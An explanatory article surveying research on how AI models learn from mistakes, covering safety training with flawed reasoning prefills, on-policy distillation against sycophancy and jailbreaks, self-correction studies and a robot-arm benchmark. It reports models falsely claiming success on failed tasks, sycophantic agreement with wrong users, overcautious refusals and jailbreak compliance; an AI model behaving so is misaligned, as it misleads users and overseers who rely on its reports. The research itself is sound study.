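1. For half of the safety-related training requests, a program fills in the first 500 words of the learner's reasoning. If the request is harmful, the words come from a weakly safety-trained model and usually begin to work out how to comply. If the request is harmless but sounds dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, they come from an overcautious model and lean towards refusing.
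2. The learner continues the reasoning and gives an answer. It does this 16 times for each request.
3. Other models score the final answers for safety or helpfulness.
4. Training makes the learner's continuations more likely if they scored above the average of the 16, and less likely if they scored below it. The supplied words don't count.

The harmless requests matter because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything. With both kinds of request, the model has to reject unsafe reasoning about harmful requests and needless caution about harmless ones.

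Step 4 works only if the attempts differ. Reinforcement learning of this type scores each attempt by its distance from the group's average, divided by the spread of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose a safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe one 0. If 12 of the 16 attempts are safe, each safe attempt gets about +0.58 and each unsafe one −1.73. If all 16 get the same score, the model learns nothing from the request. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) found that this can stall ordinary safety training on difficult harmful requests, because the attempts become alike while many are still unsafe. A flawed start may help by making failure possible on requests the model would otherwise always refuse, though Peng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

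### Results for the 8-billion-parameter model

Peng and colleagues trained copies of the same model on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones likely to prompt refusal, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Each copy learned by imitation, ordinary reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning with flawed starts. The first four rows of the table show the percentage of safe answers, and the last two show the percentage of helpful answers. A jailbreak is a request that disguises its harmful purpose.

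| Test | Before training | Imitation | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With flawed starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 57.8 | 73.5 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same, with flawed reasoning supplied | 45.1 | 57.5 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Jailbreaks, WildJailbreak collection | 24.4 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Jailbreaks, Fortress collection | 60.8 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 86.8 |
| Harmless requests, XSTest collection | 90.4 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
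| Harmless requests, Fortress collection | 90.0 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 91.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning did far better than imitation on direct requests but worse on one set of jailbreaks. It also lost 17.6 percentage points when the test supplied flawed reasoning, compared with only 1 point when training had included starting from flawed reasoning. This training's gains on jailbreaks are more informative, because those tests supplied no reasoning and so didn't resemble the training.

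Imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning both made the model refuse more harmless requests. Training from flawed starts avoided this, probably because half of the harmless requests in training came with overcautious reasoning that the model had to overcome. Performance on mathematics did not decline.

The benefit was narrower for a 14-billion-parameter model. The new method tied with ordinary reinforcement learning at 99.0% on direct harmful requests and at 96.8% on the XSTest harmless requests, but it still did better on jailbreaks and when the test supplied flawed reasoning. All the models Peng and colleagues trained were small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

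Most of these scores come from an AI judge, but human ratings are consistent with them. Three people rated 250 answers to direct requests and jailbreaks and judged 82.0% safe after ordinary reinforcement learning and 92.8% safe with flawed starts.

The model also stopped to reconsider more often, in 74% of cases on WildJailbreak compared with 44% after ordinary reinforcement learning. When the test supplied flawed reasoning, over two thirds of the first reconsiderations came more than a quarter of the way through the model's own reasoning. This suggests that the model had not just learned to spot where the supplied text ended.

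In another test, the researchers replaced the entire chain of reasoning with harmful text, so the model could only write an answer. It answered safely 98% of the time, compared with 70% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model can therefore reject harmful reasoning even when it cannot correct that reasoning first.

Peng and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to backtrack with a reset token. It gave safe answers to 84.4% of direct harmful requests and helpful answers to 75.0% of the XSTest requests, both well below the results of their own method. But it scored 78.5% on the Fortress jailbreaks, higher than the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The backtracking model learned from imitation and preference pairs, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reset token or the training method caused its lower scores.

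### Which starts help, and how many

Peng and colleagues tested whether starting a model partway through its reasoning helps regardless of whether that reasoning is safe. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the same harmful requests with unsafe reasoning, safe reasoning, or none supplied. The model trained with unsafe starts answered 89.5% of WildJailbreak requests safely, compared with 63.4% with no supplied start and 33.9% with safe starts. Training with safe starts also reduced safety on direct requests from 97.4% to 71.9%.

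A model given good reasoning to start from can earn the reward by continuing it, so it gets little practice in starting well or correcting itself. In this case, supplying correct behaviour made the model less safe than supplying nothing. However, this doesn't test imitation, because the model was never trained to reproduce the good reasoning.

The share of harmful training requests with a flawed start also matters:

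| Share with a flawed start | Safe on WildJailbreak | Safe on Fortress jailbreaks | Helpful on XSTest | Helpful on harmless Fortress requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 71.3% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| A quarter | 67.2% | 71.9% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Half | 79.3% | 80.4% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Three quarters | 85.8% | 85.2% | 91.2% | 90.4% |
| All | 80.4% | 82.7% | 89.8% | 88.8% |

Using flawed starts for every harmful request made the model both less safe and less helpful than using them for three quarters. Compared with using them for half, it made the model slightly safer against jailbreaks but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues chose half as the best compromise. They think a model that always begins from someone else's mistake doesn't learn to begin safely itself. Li and colleagues found a similar but much larger problem in robots trained only on recoveries,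 which became far worse at doing the task from the beginning.

Longer flawed starts helped up to a point. Lengthening them from 100 to 500 words raised safety on WildJailbreak from 73.9% to 83.7%. At 700 words, safety fell to 80.6%, and helpfulness on XSTest dropped from 91.2% to 86.8%.

The flawed reasoning in all these experiments came from other models, which didn't need to be similar to the model being trained. A Qwen model did almost equally well with flawed starts from a related model and from a small Llama model. The results for counter-aligned prefilling therefore show that practice in correcting errors makes a model safer, but not that the errors have to be its own. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report better resistance to jailbreaks when the model practises on its own unsafe reasoning instead.

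## Does the benefit come from the errors or from practising on one's own behaviour?

When a chatbot trains on its own unsafe reasoning, as in *Self-ReSET*, the training data contain mistakes and also consist of text the chatbot itself would write. Either property could explain why it becomes safer. FailPoint-X leaves the same question open for robots, because all its failures came from one policy.

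A learner can practise on its own behaviour without making many errors, and it can also learn from someone else's errors by copying a recording in which that person makes a mistake and repairs it. In language models, practising on the model's own output usually makes safety training more effective and less damaging to other abilities. The evidence on errors is less consistent, since adding them to the training data has helped in some tasks and hurt in others.

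### How on-policy distillation scores a word

On-policy distillation is useful for testing the effect of practice, because the same teacher model can also write examples for the learner to copy. The learner answers a request *x* one token at a time. For each token *y*ₜ that it chooses, software looks up the probability that the learner gave this token and the probability that the teacher gives it after the same text. Training reduces the average of

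$$\delta_t=\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})-\log \pi_T(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where π_θ is the learner, π_T is the teacher and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the answer so far. If δ is positive, the learner favours the token more than the teacher does, and training makes it less likely.

Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds that the answer is C, when it is really D. The learner is about to name its answer:

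| Next word | Learner's probability | Teacher's probability | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | +2.48 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.85 | −1.04 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

If the learner writes C, training pushes it strongly away from that word. The average δ, weighted by the learner's probabilities, is 0.6 × 2.48 − 0.3 × 1.04 ≈ 1.18. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

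In imitation, the teacher would write an answer, most likely D, and training would raise the learner's probability of D. Imitation and on-policy distillation do much the same thing for a single word. They differ more over a whole answer, because only on-policy distillation is likely to teach the learner what to write after it has written two sentences in favour of C.

In on-policy distillation, δ is close to zero where learner and teacher already agree, so training changes little there. The learner therefore learns mainly from its errors, meaning words the teacher would have avoided. Comparing this method with imitation can show that practice helps, but not that practice without errors would help as much.

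### One teacher, used in two ways

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using a frozen copy of the learner as the teacher, so the teacher had no knowledge the learner lacked. The teacher received a cleaner version of each request. In training to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, the learner received a question with a remark such as "THE ANSWER IS C", while the teacher received only the question. One version of the learner copied answers that the teacher had written beforehand. The other wrote its own answers, and the teacher scored them word by word.

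Across three models, the untrained versions repeated the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time, those trained by imitation 11.2%, and those trained on-policy 8.1%. The models would have given some of these wrong answers anyway, so a stricter measure subtracts the rate at which each model gives the same wrong answer without the user's remark. On-policy training cut the remainder by 76–85%, depending on the model, and imitation cut it by 36–72%.

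For jailbreaks, the teacher saw the plain harmful request, which it refused, and the learner saw a disguised version. Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of new jailbreaks. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. It succeeded on about 97% of harmful requests against the undefended models, 5% after imitation and almost none after on-policy training. Imitation therefore provided most of the protection. The remaining difference came from two Qwen models, where the attacker succeeded on 12% and 4% of requests after imitation, compared with 0% and 1% after on-policy training. The paper's abstract and introduction give a figure of 87% in two incompatible ways, and neither fits these results.

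The two methods differed more in their effect on general ability. After imitation training against sycophancy, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 percentage points on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while on-policy training lowered its scores by at most about 7 points. Imitation training against jailbreaks reduced the same model to single-digit scores on all three tests. The losses that Han and colleagues single out are all in this one model, so they show that imitation training can severely reduce general ability but don't show that it usually does.

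Some of the on-policy advantage may come from a richer signal, since the imitator saw only the teacher's chosen words and not its probabilities.

### When the examples are already the model's own

Imitation might weaken a model's abilities simply because the examples come from another source. A model that copies another's way of reasoning may lose some of its own, and researchers call the resulting loss of ability the safety tax. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested this with a baseline called ThinkSafe, in which the model writes its own examples. An instruction steers the model towards refusing harmful requests, a filter keeps the safe answers, and the model then learns to give such answers without the instruction.

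These examples are in the model's own style but are still off-policy, because they stay fixed while the model changes. In the on-policy alternative, the model answered without help, and a frozen copy of the model, given a safety instruction, scored each word. The table gives averages calculated from the paper's results for five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The safety score is 100 minus the average rate of harmful answers and needless refusals on five tests.

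| Training | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| Imitating a larger model's answers | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| Imitating the model's own filtered answers | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 89.7 | 67.9 |

Switching to examples the model wrote itself improved safety a lot but reasoning by only one point. On-policy training added another 4 points of safety and 3 of reasoning, which removed most of the loss in reasoning. So the origin of the examples can't fully explain why imitation weakens reasoning.

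The safety gain varied a good deal between models. It was 8.9 points for one of the smallest but only 0.3 for Qwen3-8B, which gave slightly more harmful answers than after imitation but offset this with fewer needless refusals. A smaller Qwen model gave far fewer harmful answers but refused needlessly more often.

Resistance to attack was similarly mixed. When an attacker supplied the opening of a harmful answer, on-policy training did better than imitation in all five models. In one of them, the attack's success rate fell from 14.3% to 3.6%. But on-policy training did worse in three of the five against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers.

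The choice of teacher instruction may also have contributed. Fu and colleagues tested 30 instructions and picked the one that most often turned the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones, whereas the baseline reproduced an earlier method. In their tests, models trained with weaker instructions ended up more harmful.

A teacher also has to be able to correct an answer that the learner has started badly. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, let the teacher take over partway through the learner's answers and found that the teacher's success rate fell steeply as the unsafe opening got longer. Beyond a certain length, the teacher's scores no longer lead towards a safe answer, so training on them can do harm. This is the language-model counterpart of recoverability, since a mistake is useful for training only while the expert can still correct it.

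Liu and colleagues also found that about 8% of tokens carried 80% of the teacher's signal, and that roughly half of that portion had nothing to do with safety, because the safety instruction had also changed the teacher's style. Their method cuts the learner's answers short at the length where rescue still works, then extends the limit as the learner improves. It trains on only the safety-relevant words, about 2% of the total. It outperformed full on-policy distillation on safety and reasoning with about half the computation spent on writing answers, so more practice on one's own behaviour is not always better.

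### Safety that lasts through later training

Further training on a harmless task can undo a model's safety, as Qi and colleagues found with Llama. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make safety last by transferring it from a teacher model, SafeLM, to an ordinary model of the same size (1.7 billion parameters). SafeLM's developers had rewritten the most harmful web pages in its training data as refusals or educational articles. This early training makes SafeLM's safety hard to remove, but the model is weak at other tasks.

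All the students also received ordinary safety training. The researchers then trained each of them on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests:

| Student's safety training | Harmful before mathematics | Harmful after mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| With off-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% |
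| With on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| With on-policy distillation from an ordinary safety-trained model | 1.8% | 15.8% |

The student that learned from SafeLM's own text did very well at first but ended about one point worse than the student with ordinary training. That difference is too small to prove that copying did harm, but copying added no lasting protection. On-policy training from the wrong teacher didn't add lasting protection either. For that, the student needed both practice on its own text and a teacher with lasting safety.

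Shang and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the probabilities of individual words. Where the original model would have written something harmful, on-policy training lowered the probability of the harmful words much more than off-policy training did. SafeLM's own text rarely reaches such places.

Besides training on different text, the two versions measured disagreement in opposite directions, and either difference could have affected the results. The on-policy version penalised the student for favouring words to which the teacher gave low probability, while the off-policy version penalised it for giving too little probability to the teacher's words. When at least 20% of the later training examples were harmful, the on-policy student was no safer than the one with ordinary training.

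### Does practice erase less because it changes less?

The smaller losses of ability may have a simple cause: on-policy training starts from what the model already does, so it tends to change the model less. Suppose a model answers a new kind of question wrongly 50% of the time, correctly in style A 49% of the time, and correctly in style B 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can remove the wrong ones and leave the styles in proportion, at 98% and 2%. Imitation of a teacher that always uses style B moves the model to 100% style B. Both models now answer perfectly, but their KL divergences from the original are very different:

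$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.49}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01}\approx 0.69\qquad\qquad 1.00\ln\frac{1.00}{0.01}\approx 4.6$$

*RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld and colleagues, proposed that this distance determines how much a model forgets. When reinforcement learning and imitation reached similar performance on a new task, the model trained by imitation had lost more of its earlier abilities. In a small experiment with images of digits, the results for both methods fell on a single curve when forgetting was plotted against distance from the original model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. An engineer can measure it using only the new task.

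If the theory is right, a model that imitates examples close to its own behaviour should also forget little. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found this when models imitated text from a model trained with reinforcement learning. But its overall correlation between distance and forgetting was only 0.52, so distance accounted for about a quarter of the variation, and some models that moved further forgot less. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also concluded that distance doesn't fully predict forgetting. In a 3-billion-parameter model learning to answer science questions, imitation was faster but disrupted more of the internal circuits behind earlier abilities. *Learning without Overwriting* describes a rival explanation, in which imitation makes the updates for different tasks conflict.

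The choice of teacher also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model were both trained to imitate the same larger Qwen model. The Gemma model got worse on a much broader range of tests, presumably because the teacher's style was less like its own. The Qwen student even scored higher than the models trained by reinforcement learning on a hard science test.

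Training settings may explain some of the reported damage. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that imitation causes far less forgetting than earlier studies reported if engineers choose the settings to preserve old abilities as well as to gain new ones. On-policy self-distillation could also cause severe forgetting when pushed for the last improvements on the new task. A collapse to single-digit scores, like gpt-oss-20b's, might therefore be partly avoidable without changing the method.

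The distance theory explains why on-policy safety training might do less damage to a model's other abilities. It doesn't directly explain why one kind of safety was harder to erase in the SafeLM experiments, where every student later went through the same mathematics training. Lower probabilities for harmful words in the student's own continuations explain this more directly.

### What mistakes add

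*Agentic-Teacher* (2026) compared two sets of robot training data that both began with the learner's own behaviour. It collected 50 attempts per task from a robot policy. One copy of the policy trained on the successful attempts. Another trained on repaired versions of the failed attempts, which an AI agent produced by diagnosing the failures and writing short programs to correct them. On one set of simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 79.4% to 81.4% with the successes and to 87.8% with the repairs. On another set, it rose from 80.4% to 85.2% with the successes and to 90.6% with the repairs.

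The policy therefore improved less from practising on its own successes than from having its failures corrected. But the corrections also added the agent's knowledge of what to do, which the successes didn't, so the failures may have been valuable mainly because they showed where the policy needed that knowledge.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, studied mistakes made by a teacher model rather than by the learner. A terminal agent is a language model that types commands into a computer and reads the output. The researchers had the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, attempt each of about 1,100 hard tasks five times. They then trained student models on either the shortest or the longest successful attempt at each task. The longest attempts contained more commands that produced errors (an average of 3.8, compared with 2.7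 in the shortest), and so more examples of recovery.

The students didn't benefit from training on the longest attempts. On a separate test, the smaller student solved 5.2% of tasks after training on the longest attempts and 6.0% after training on the shortest, while the larger one solved 12.7% and 13.9%, respectively. These gaps are small, and the longer attempts differed in more than their errors. Training also taught the students to reproduce every command, including the mistaken ones, which may have cancelled any benefit from seeing the recoveries.

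Whether the teacher checked before it acted, for instance by reading a file before editing it, seemed to matter more. A larger student trained on successful attempts with more of these checks solved 14.6% of test tasks, compared with 11.8% when it was trained on successful attempts at the same tasks with fewer checks. In another test on a larger dataset, Yang and colleagues left out the training signal for the relevant checks, and success fell from 20.6% to 17.2%. Leaving it out for the same number of randomly chosen steps reduced success only to 19.1%.

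A student can learn good habits even from failed attempts. When trained on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts, the larger student solved 16.1% of the test tasks, slightly more than a student trained on 8,100 successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger agent that checked less often. The smaller student did badly when trained on the failures. Failed attempts contain many sensible steps that a capable student may learn, but this result is not evidence that it learned anything from the errors themselves.

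### Keeping a mistake in view without copying it

Developers can avoid teaching the mistake along with the recovery. In an example from Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory2Gym*, a customer-service agent looks up an account by email and gets an error. It then asks for the customer's name and postcode and tries again. The failed lookup and the error message stay in the training example, so the model reads them, but training doesn't reward it for predicting the failed lookup. Written as a formula, the loss is

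$$L=-\sum_t m_t\,\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid c_t)$$

where *a*ₜ is the action at step *t* and *c*ₜ is everything the agent could see beforehand. The mask *m*ₜ is 0 for the failed lookup and 1 for the recovery. The model learns what to do after a failed lookup without a direct push towards making one. Peng and colleagues did the same with supplied flawed reasoning.

Hu and colleagues also mask actions that worked but that the agent had no good reason to take, such as using an account number it had never seen. Only 10% of the nearly 35,000 candidate recordings included an approved action after a real error, so the researchers built new tasks that provoke errors and require recovery. Models trained with the full method scored 17 to 30 points higher on average over three tests, but masking was only one part of that method.

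*ReTerm* (2026) applies masking to the learner's own mistakes. The learner attempts a task several times, a stronger model continues from the failed attempts, and the learner is then trained to imitate only the stronger model's words. This is close to DAgger, but it also discards recoveries in which the stronger model keeps repeating commands that don't work.

Even carefully checked corrections can make an agent worse. Sina's *AI智能体会犯错，但没人认真记录过这5万次失败* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title refers to 50,000 unrecorded failures, describes a dataset of AI agents' natural mistakes from the research group Apodex. The researchers returned to the moment before a suspected mistake and ran the agent twice, once with a proposed correction and once with the original action. In 3,062 such pairs, the agent succeeded 51.1% of the time with the correction and 18.4% with the original action. Nearly a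 fifth of the supposed mistakes could therefore succeed on another try, and without this check the researchers would have credited some of those successes to the correction.

The researchers then compared training on successful attempts alone with several ways of using the corrections. In a simplified online shop, keeping the mistake, its consequences and the correction in the training example raised success by 6.7 percentage points. In a text adventure, every method that used corrections did worse than training on successes alone, in the worst case by almost 10 points. Many of the new failures there came from running out of steps, much as the robots trained only on recoveries in FailPoint-X ran out of time.

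Another method removed the mistake from the training examples and taught the right action for the moment just before it. According to Sina, agents trained this way scored 5.2 points lower than the untrained model in ALFWorld and 9.3 points lower in ScienceWorld, two established test environments. Copying mistakes can't explain those losses, because the method had removed them.

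## Can a machine tell that it has made a mistake?

In most of the experiments described so far, a person or a stronger model found the mistake and supplied the correction. A machine working alone has to detect that something has gone wrong, diagnose the cause and repair the damage. Each step can fail on its own. If a root jams the delivery cart's front wheel, the cart may not detect that it has stopped. It may detect the stop but attribute it to a weak motor and push harder. Or it may identify the root but be unable to reverse around it.

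In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested error detection and correction separately on three older language models solving school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its wrong solutions but corrected only 27% when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku detected only 10% but corrected 29%, probably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer without the model detecting the error. The test used only wrong solutions, so a model that labelled every solution wrong would have scored perfectly on detection.

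### Reviewing an answer without help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, without outside information about whether the first answer was right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On a common-sense test whose wrong options often look plausible, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

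Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop the model's reviews once its answer was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. The key prevented the model from changing right answers into wrong ones, which it couldn't reliably avoid by itself.

Simple arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Let *A* be the share of first answers that are right. If a review corrects a fraction *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction *b* of the right ones, then

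$$\text{change in accuracy}=c\,(1-A)-b\,A$$

GPT-4's accuracy, *A*, was 0.955. Correcting every wrong answer would have added 4.5 percentage points, but changing 5% of the right ones to wrong would have subtracted 4.8. A machine that is usually right therefore needs to be very good at recognising its errors, or revising its answers can lower its accuracy.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models were poor at finding reasoning errors but could correct them when given their location.

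### Training a model to correct itself

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues first tried to teach a model to correct itself by having it imitate recorded corrections. They collected a Gemini model's attempts at mathematics problems, then trained one version of the model on wrong answers paired with right ones and another on its own successful revisions, plus cases where it had kept a correct answer.

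Their alternative, SCoRe, used reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts the model produced during training. The table shows the results when each model tried a second time without being told whether its first answer was right. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Training | First try right | Second try right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
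| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Imitating its own good revisions | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Models trained to imitate recorded corrections often learned to make few changes or none. As training went on, they also got better at correcting the fixed set of old first answers in the recordings and worse at correcting the new ones they produced themselves.

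A programming test shows the second weakness especially clearly. The imitating model and the SCoRe model did about equally well at repairing faulty programs written by a different model, succeeding 59.8% and 60.6% of the time. But when they revised their own programs, the imitating model's score fell by 1.8 points, while the SCoRe model's rose by 12.2.

Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't solve the problem either. A model can score just as well in training by giving its best answer first and leaving it alone, so it has no particular reason to learn correction. SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second answer while its first answers stay close to the original model's. In the second, it learns from both tries, and the second try earns a bonus:

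$$\text{bonus}=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer scores a total of 3 over both tries, keeping a right answer scores 2, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −1. In principle, this scoring rewards a deliberate mistake on the first try, but first-try accuracy rose. Without the bonus, the second try raised mathematics accuracy by 2.6 points instead of 4.4.

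SCoRe improved results on mathematics mostly by teaching the model when to leave an answer alone. The trained model changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones than the original did, but it corrected only slightly more wrong answers. On programming, it also learned to correct more mistakes, changing 15.2% of all answers from wrong to right, compared with 7.9% before training.

### What newer models can check

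More recent models can often improve their answers without special training if the answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles that required choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions held. Such puzzles can be hard to solve, but checking a solution only means going through the list. When the models reviewed their answers, they removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

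The results were less impressive on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right but 9.3% from right to wrong, for a gain of just over one point. In a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and did worse. Stav and colleagues didn't test whether a review works better than using the same computation to produce several independent answers. That comparison matters because Huang and colleagues had found that a majority vote among independent answers beat a debate between copies of a model.

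Models trained to reason at length also seem more likely to go back and check a step when nothing has visibly gone wrong. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes this from correcting a visible error, such as a contradiction, and reports that reasoning models consistently made such checks, while ordinary language models rarely did. The checks matter because some faulty reasoning contains no obvious contradiction to trigger a correction.

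A model's internal activity may contain more information about an error than its answer does. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found an internal signal that predicted which errors a model could correct, although nothing in the model's outward behaviour did. The paper argues that a model needs a separate signal of this kind because the signal that selected the answer will favour it.

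A model can fail to correct an error even after the error has been found. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that the main problem for four small open models was noticing errors while reasoning, but the models also solved fewer than 40% of problems when the location of the error was known.

### Forty tasks with hidden traps

A mathematics problem doesn't change while a model works on it, but a robot's mistake can change the scene it has to work with. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models could notice and fix their own failures while controlling a simulated robot arm. The models received camera pictures, sent movement commands and could write programs to analyse the pictures.

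Xie and colleagues distinguish slips from traps. A robot that misses a cup by a centimetre has slipped, and trying again may be enough. In a trap, the obvious plan fails every time. In one task, a key turns only anticlockwise. In another, a thin card lies flat on a board, so the robot has to slide it over the edge to grip it.

The benchmark has 40 tasks with three variations each. The tasks involve misaligned controls, objects that get disturbed along the way, blocked grasps, deceptive shapes, or hidden weight and friction, and six long tasks combine several of these problems. For every variation, a scripted robot that knew the hidden cause succeeded, while one that followed the standard plan failed. This confirmed that the task was possible but that repeating the standard plan wouldn't solve it.

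Each model had up to three attempts. During an attempt, it was not told whether it had succeeded, and any damage it caused remained. An attempt ended when the model declared that it had finished or used up its allowance. The scene then usually went back to the start, with the same trap in place.

| Model | First attempt, no errors | First attempt, after a repair | All first-attempt successes | Success within three attempts |
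|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.7% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.0% | 32.5% | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 5.0% | 42.5% | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 20.0% |

GPT-6 Astra made and repaired an error in 87% of its successful first attempts, and Opus 5.5 did so in 68%. These two models succeeded on 67–100% of first attempts when controls were misaligned, objects were disturbed or grasps were blocked. Their success fell to 20% when shapes were deceptive and 33% when physical properties were hidden. The strongest models could therefore correct many errors they could see, but often had trouble when the cause was hidden.

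### Knowing the cause

To find out which step was failing, Xie and colleagues gave fresh copies of the same model the records of failed first attempts at eight of the harder tasks. Each copy had one try. The researchers told some copies only that the earlier attempt had failed, and gave others progressively more information. They started from 15 failures for Opus 5.5, 14 for GPT-6 Astra and 18 for Sonnet 5.5, and ran every case twice.

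| Information about the failure | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Also how far the result was from the goal | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| Also the hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| Also a repair that works | 83% | 86% | 58% |

Information about the cause more than doubled the success rate of all three models. With this information, Opus 5.5 almost always succeeded, so it could evidently carry out the repairs. Sonnet 5.5 still failed in more than a third of its tries, partly because it was clumsier with the arm. It kept hold of an object on the first grasp only 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5.

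Telling Opus 5.5 exactly what to do was no better than telling it the cause. Xie and colleagues think the model sometimes followed the instructions too rigidly when a movement went slightly wrong, but the difference was only three tries out of 30.

When the models did not identify the cause of a failure, they tended to change minor details and repeat the decision that caused it. In one task, a card with a hidden weight at one end tips off a shelf if the robot slides out the heavy end first. After this happened, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid out the same end again in 10 of 11 retries. When the leading models missed the cause, about half the time they blamed an imprecise movement and adjusted its speed, force or distance.

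Remembering earlier attempts still helped. On tasks where the scene reset, models that kept their full history did better within three attempts than models that started each retry afresh. The advantage ranged from 11 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 25 for GPT-6 Astra.

Opus 5.5 corrected more of its failures when its memory contained more detail. It failed 57 of its first attempts on these tasks. Within two more attempts, it solved 14 of them with no memory, 22 with the earlier pictures, 29 when it also had the robot's position readings and status messages, and 36 with its full history, including its commands and reasoning. The fuller records gave the model more evidence for working out the cause, but 21 cases remained unsolved even with the full history.

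### Explaining away a warning

Some of the worst failures happened after a model had noticed a warning sign. In the Clear Cover task, the robot has to put two blue cubes into a box with a nearly invisible lid. In one attempt, the arm repeatedly stopped too high as Opus 5.5 lowered a cube. The model decided that the cube had reached the bottom of the box and let go. It later reported that the cubes were "all resting flat and verified", although both blue cubes were lying on the lid.

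By contrast, a copy that knew about the lid lowered the closed, empty gripper until it met resistance, used the measured height to push the lid off from the side, and then put the cubes in the box.

On Clear Cover and a similar task with transparent end caps, models claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the model noted something odd in its written reasoning and then explained it as normal. The model had inspected the scene after the final release in only 14% of the false claims. But looking again doesn't help much if a transparent lid looks like an open box. Telling Opus 5.5 to verify every goal raised its success rate only from 0% to 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause.

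Models also overlooked damage to work they had already finished. On the tasks where the researchers tracked this, a later movement undid a completed step in 36% of Opus 5.5's attempts and about half of GPT-6 Astra's. The robot restored everything it had undone in only 10–32% of these attempts, depending on the model. Once a model had marked a step in its plan as done, it rarely checked that step again.

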